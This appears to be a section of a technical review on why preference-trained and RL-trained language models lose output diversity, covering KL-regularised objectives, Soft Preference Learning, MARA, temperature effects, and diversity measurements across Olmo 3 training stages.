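*PreFT* (2026) most directly tests whether the effect of an intervention on the prompt fades. It trains adapters, small additions to a model's weights, that are active only while the model processes the prompt. The researchers expected the adapters' influence to weaken as the response got longer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for texts of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and measured how closely the output matched the requested length.

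The expected fading did not occur with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Across four length ranges, the version active only on the prompt followed the same pattern as the version active throughout. This is encouraging, but the adapter acted on the whole prompt rather than only its last token. Length is also an unusual preference because the model satisfies it by stopping at the right time, whereas it has to maintain a tone or point of view in every paragraph.

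Another adapter, DiReFT, which edits hidden states, failed in a different way. Its prompt-only version wrote long texts whatever length the user had requested. If the adapter's influence had faded, long responses would have returned to the original model's behaviour, but they did not. The influence lasted but no longer reflected the user's preference.

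## Why samples become alike, and whether the mismatch is to blame

When sampled several times on one prompt, a preference-trained model often gives the same content in slightly different words. This loss of diversity is a separate problem from the repeated-token collapse that some ranking losses cause. Whole-response labels could be the cause, but so could the training objective. If the objective has a narrow optimum, even a model that learned it perfectly would give nearly the same answer every time.

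### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the usual objective does when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. With unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry model sets the gap between their rewards to log [p / (1 − p)]. Putting that gap into the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective gives

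π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer y to y′, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent 1/β is 10, which raises the odds to 4^10, or about 1.05 million to 1. A policy whose reference model favours neither response then writes y rather than y′ 99.9999% of the time. Only β = 1 would reproduce the 80/20 split, and developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Even a 52% majority becomes 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

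The same happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four proposals get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal policy would pick the first proposal 99.996% of the time.

Amplifying the majority is not always bad. Raters disagree on about 37% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and much of this disagreement is probably random error, which a majority vote would remove. Amplifying the majority is more troubling for questions of value or taste, where the minority isn't mistaken.

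The calculation does not involve tokens. It applies to a one-letter survey answer as much as to an essay, so labels on individual tokens would not remove the effect. The calculation assumes that the 80/20 split can be inferred from the training data. If each pair has only one label, the split can be inferred only from the labels on similar pairs.

### A separate term for variety

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

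KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. It is high when those responses are improbable under the reference model. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y) over the same responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, but removing it would make matters worse, because the optimum would then put all the probability on the highest-reward response. The better version of their complaint is that β controls both terms at once. Raising β protects variety but also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own coefficient α:

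E[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The optimal policy becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) exp( r(x, y) / α )

Setting α = β restores the usual objective. At α = 1, an 80/20 split stays 80/20 if the reference model is neutral. If β is 0.1 and the reference model favours y′ by 9 to 1, y still gets 76%. As with DPO, there is a version that trains directly on pairs:

L_SPL = −E log σ( α log [π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x)] − β log [π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

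In the chat experiments, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's dialogues and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They compared SPL at different values of α with DPO at different sampling temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that exclude improbable tokens.

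In the mathematics experiments, a problem counted as solved if any of up to 128 samples was correct. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL beat DPO by 10% at 128 samples and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. SPL needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. Variety helps most on hard problems because, over many samples, a small increase in a low success rate can greatly raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer. If the success rate per sample rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 128 samples succeeds rises from 12% to 47%. A fall from 50% to 40% on an easy problem barely changes that chance.

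SPL also improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on two multiple-choice tests, where DPO had made it worse than in the starting model. The model answers these tests with a single letter, so its overconfidence after DPO can't come from spreading one label over many tokens.

These gains are useful, but they are not clear evidence for the majority calculation. One setting that worked well in mathematics, α = 0.12 with β = 0.1, would at the optimum turn an 80% majority into 99.999% instead of 99.9999%, so proportional representation is unlikely to be the reason it worked. The main comparison also kept β at 0.1 for DPO, so it doesn't show how much a larger β would have achieved without a second coefficient.

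### Both directions of KL can give a narrow target

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is called forward KL. As a rule of thumb, reverse KL concentrates on one kind of response while forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, accepted for ICLR 2026) that this rule can mislead in reinforcement learning. The rule describes what happens when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence.

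For reverse KL, the optimal policy satisfies

log [π(y_1) / π(y_2)] = log [π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] + [R(y_1) − R(y_2)] / β

where R is the reward. If the reference probabilities are equal, a small difference in reward can decide everything. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the better response becomes more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal policy as in the reference model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. If the reference model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

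For a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy has a different form:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratio unchanged. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the weaker response gets about 0.5%. That is still a narrow target, but far less extreme than under reverse KL. The direction of the penalty therefore seems to matter more than the paper's argument suggests. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that penalties of the covering kind improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over several attempts.

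#### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks out the responses in a batch whose reward is at least τ. The most probable of these under the reference model becomes the anchor z, and every good response y receives the reward

R′(y) = R(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

The bonus for a rare response exactly offsets its low reference probability, so at the optimum all good responses are equally probable. The change in reward can be tiny. At β = 0.01, the bonus is 0.027 for a method that the reference model uses one-fifteenth as often as the anchor.

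In a simple test, Qwen2.5 3B was rewarded for writing either 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. In many runs with MARA, it wrote both about equally often.

The ordinary runs probably collapsed further than the objective requires. When ones and twos have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them, which would be a complete collapse only if the base model hardly ever wrote one of the two numbers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.5. One gradient step of size 1 raises the logits of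 the correct answers by 0.2 and 0.05, so their ratio grows from 4 to 4.6 although they have the same reward. The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. If each update treats the divided reward as fixed, training settles where probability is proportional to reward, so two equally good answers become equally common.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on open-ended prompts from real users. One baseline was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the answers to the test prompts.

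| Method | Reward from second model | Variety of phrases | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA had the highest rewards and the most varied phrasing, but it did not restore the semantic diversity that reinforcement learning had removed. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a reasonably clear gain. In a separate drug-design test, MARA produced about 4% more unique high-reward molecules than the baseline, and 11 to 12% more at a stricter threshold.

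The method has a weakness with long text. Log-probability falls with length, so longer good responses tend to get larger bonuses. At β = 0.001, a response whose log-probability is 200 lower than the anchor's earns an extra 0.2. Strange text also earns a bonus for its low probability if the reward model wrongly scores it above τ.

### Temperature for tokens and for whole responses

Sampling temperature affects variety differently when applied to whole responses than when applied to each token. Suppose response A has probability 0.4, and three other responses, which all start with token B, have probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.25 raises probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them. This increases A's probability to 0.842 when applied to whole responses, but reduces it to 0.165 when applied to each token, below the 0.278 of each B response.

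| Sampling | A | Each B response | Chance that two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.400 | 0.200 | 28% |
| Whole-response temperature 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.053 | 72% |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.278 | 26% |
| Whole-response temperature 2 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 26% |
| Token temperature 2 | 0.449 | 0.184 | 30% |

Token temperature has this effect because the first choice is between A, at 0.4, and the three B responses, at a combined 0.6. Sharpening favours B, although no single response that starts with B is as probable as A. At temperature 2 the effect reverses, and two samples become slightly more likely to match, even though people raise the temperature to get more variety. In ordinary text, with hundreds of choices, a higher token temperature usually does increase variety, but it has another drawback.

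In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse that drawback with two measures. Precision is high when the model's text is plausible under the target distribution, and recall is high when the model covers much of that distribution. At most positions in a text, grammar and meaning rule out nearly the whole vocabulary, but the softmax still gives every token some probability. A higher temperature increases the combined probability of these unacceptable tokens. If it is 0.1% at each step, 74% of 300-token responses avoid them, but if it is 1%, only 5% do.

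In the paper's simplified model, raising the temperature often increases recall at first but then reduces it below its original level, because the extra variety is bad text. Verine and colleagues therefore recommend training a language model for broad coverage, then lowering the temperature if quality matters more. They modified several training losses to favour recall, and this improved recall in most of their experiments.

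SPL also builds variety in during training. Its optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy at a whole-response temperature of α/β, so it preserves DPO's ranking of responses by probability. In one example, the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 changed some details but also produced fragments of code and words that don't exist. SPL at a whole-response temperature of 2 varied the names and relationships with much less damage.

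SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at a whole-response temperature of 11, although the exact optimum at that temperature probably would. If each token were independent of the ones before it, whole-response and token temperature would give identical distributions, and a token temperature of 11 turns any text into nonsense. SPL probably avoids this because its loss only compares pairs of sensible responses, so training never moves probability to the vast number of senseless ones. SPL's advantage may therefore come as much from incomplete training as from whole-response temperature.

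SPL's models sample at an ordinary temperature of 1, so token-by-token generation can express this kind of variety. Applying a whole-response temperature during sampling instead would require summing over all possible continuations, which is intractable.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters and 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt. It measures diversity in four ways:

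- **Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD)** counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the samples, with a correction for length. It reflects variety of wording.
- **Embedding distance** is the average distance between pairs of samples after a separate model has turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It is near 0 when the samples all mean the same, and this is the study's main measure of semantic diversity.
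- **Logical diversity** uses a classifier that estimates whether one sample implies or contradicts another. Values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh implications.
- **The Vendi score** converts the embedding distances into an effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16 for 16 samples.

The Olmo developers trained three lines of models from the same base. The Think line, which reasons before answering, learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two teacher models. The Instruct line, which answers directly, learned from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero line went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

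| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest drop in diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses a token-level loss and no preference labels. Diversity can therefore fall severely without a whole-response signal. DPO also removed a lot of diversity in the Instruct line, so preference training can contribute when responses are still varied before it begins.

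The RL-Zero result is only weak evidence that whole-response rewards don't make samples alike, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that hardly changes will keep most of its diversity. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

On a story-writing task, the trained models used more varied language but told more similar stories. Think's EAD rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's EAD may have been low partly because it repeated itself within each story. A judge model preferred Think's stories in over 97% of comparisons with the base model's, so some of the lost diversity was probably bad writing.

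#### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 samples and then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance between all samples fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, and the distance between correct samples fell from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the drop therefore remained without the wrong answers.

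Overall, real narrowing accounts for 57 to 64% of the drop in mathematics in the study, 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. These shares are approximate. The measure needs at least two correct samples per prompt, so the base model's average may cover fewer and easier problems than Think's.

Real narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning answered about 49% correctly on the first try, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

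#### What the comparisons can't separate

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data, especially the two teachers behind the Think line. This is plausible, but no experiment assigned the data at random while holding everything else fixed. The two lines differ in sources, format and preference pairs as well as in the number of teachers. They also differ in starting point. Supervised training of the Instruct line began from the Think model after its own supervised stage, and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level.

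The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning. Diversity rose on summaries but stayed low on most other tasks, which contradicts their conclusion that this did not restore diversity on any task. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it roughly doubled on two news datasets. Quality fell sharply, so the extra variety may not have been useful.

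Finally, all models generated text at a token temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same setting for all models is fair, but a low temperature can affect a broad distribution very differently from a narrow one. The percentages could therefore change with the decoding settings.

### Supervised training can also restore variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute the idea that models are always too uniform. They compare a model with the population it should imitate, using the probability that two independent answers match:

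C(π) = Σ_a π(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the population's. The model has too little variety if R is above 1 and too much if R is below 1. If people split 80/20 between two answers, C is 0.68. A model that splits 95/5 then has an R of 1.33, and one that picks each answer half the time has an R of 0.74.

For a model trained on a limited sample, the average ratio over many training runs is

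E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

where p is the population's distribution. Variance measures how much the trained probabilities differ between runs. Squared bias measures how far their average is from p. Both push the ratio up. The alignment term is 2 Σ_a p(a) b(a), where b(a) is the average error in the probability of answer a. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages produced errors in both directions.

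The more practical test used three large opinion surveys and four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered as a member of a demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, making them much more uniform than the people they imitated. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, the median was within 10% of the correct level for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on less data could make the ratio worse. For one Qwen model, it started close to the correct level but rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

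The researchers compared the structure of model-written programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same programming problems. Programs from two Gemma models initially varied less than the human solutions, while those from two Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

These results fit well with the Olmo study. Both come from supervised training with an ordinary token-level loss. Training on two teachers' text coincided with a large loss of diversity, while training on answers from thousands of people restored it. In each case, the model's outputs seem to have become about as varied as its training examples.

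The collision ratio is a limited measure of representation because it does not depend on which answer is popular. A model that reverses the population's 80/20 split still has a perfect ratio of 1. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for long text. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in C is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ π), so guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires a KL divergence below 0.01, or about 0.00003 per token for a 300-token response. They acknowledge that narrowing caused by the preference objective persists however much preference data there is.

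### Tokens, target or data

The majority calculation and the analysis of KL targets suggest that the training target makes samples alike, since both hold for single-token responses. The Olmo and survey studies suggest that the data does too, although only the survey study directly changed the amount of data. The temperature example depends on tokens, but it concerns decoding, and the difference disappears at temperature 1.

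A whole-response reward could still make samples more alike through poor credit assignment. When a story scores well, GRPO reinforces all of its choices, including arbitrary ones such as a character's name. The updates to arbitrary choices cancel on average, but in one batch the best stories may happen to share a name. The model then uses that name more often, and a weak KL penalty does little to reverse the change. Token-level credit could prevent this by not reinforcing irrelevant choices. However, the collapse in the test with ones and twos shows that such drift can happen even in short responses, so better credit assignment would be only a partial remedy.

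Small errors in token probabilities can also add up to a large drop in variety. Suppose a story involves 20 independent choices between two equally good options. If training shifts each choice from 50/50 to 60/40, the chance that two stories agree on all 20 more than doubles. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Banayeeanzade and others that attributes reduced diversity across responses to miscalibrated token probabilities. But such errors can arise under any training loss, including the token-level loss of supervised fine-tuning.

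Comparisons between preference losses don't show whether the mismatch is to blame either. Of the two token-level losses, TBPO gave more varied samples than DPO, and TIS-DPO gave more repetitive ones, but both also differ from DPO in their targets and in how strongly they update the model. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same rewards, giving one group credit for individual tokens and the other a single score per response. Both groups would need the same optimal policy, and researchers would compare their samples at temperature 1.
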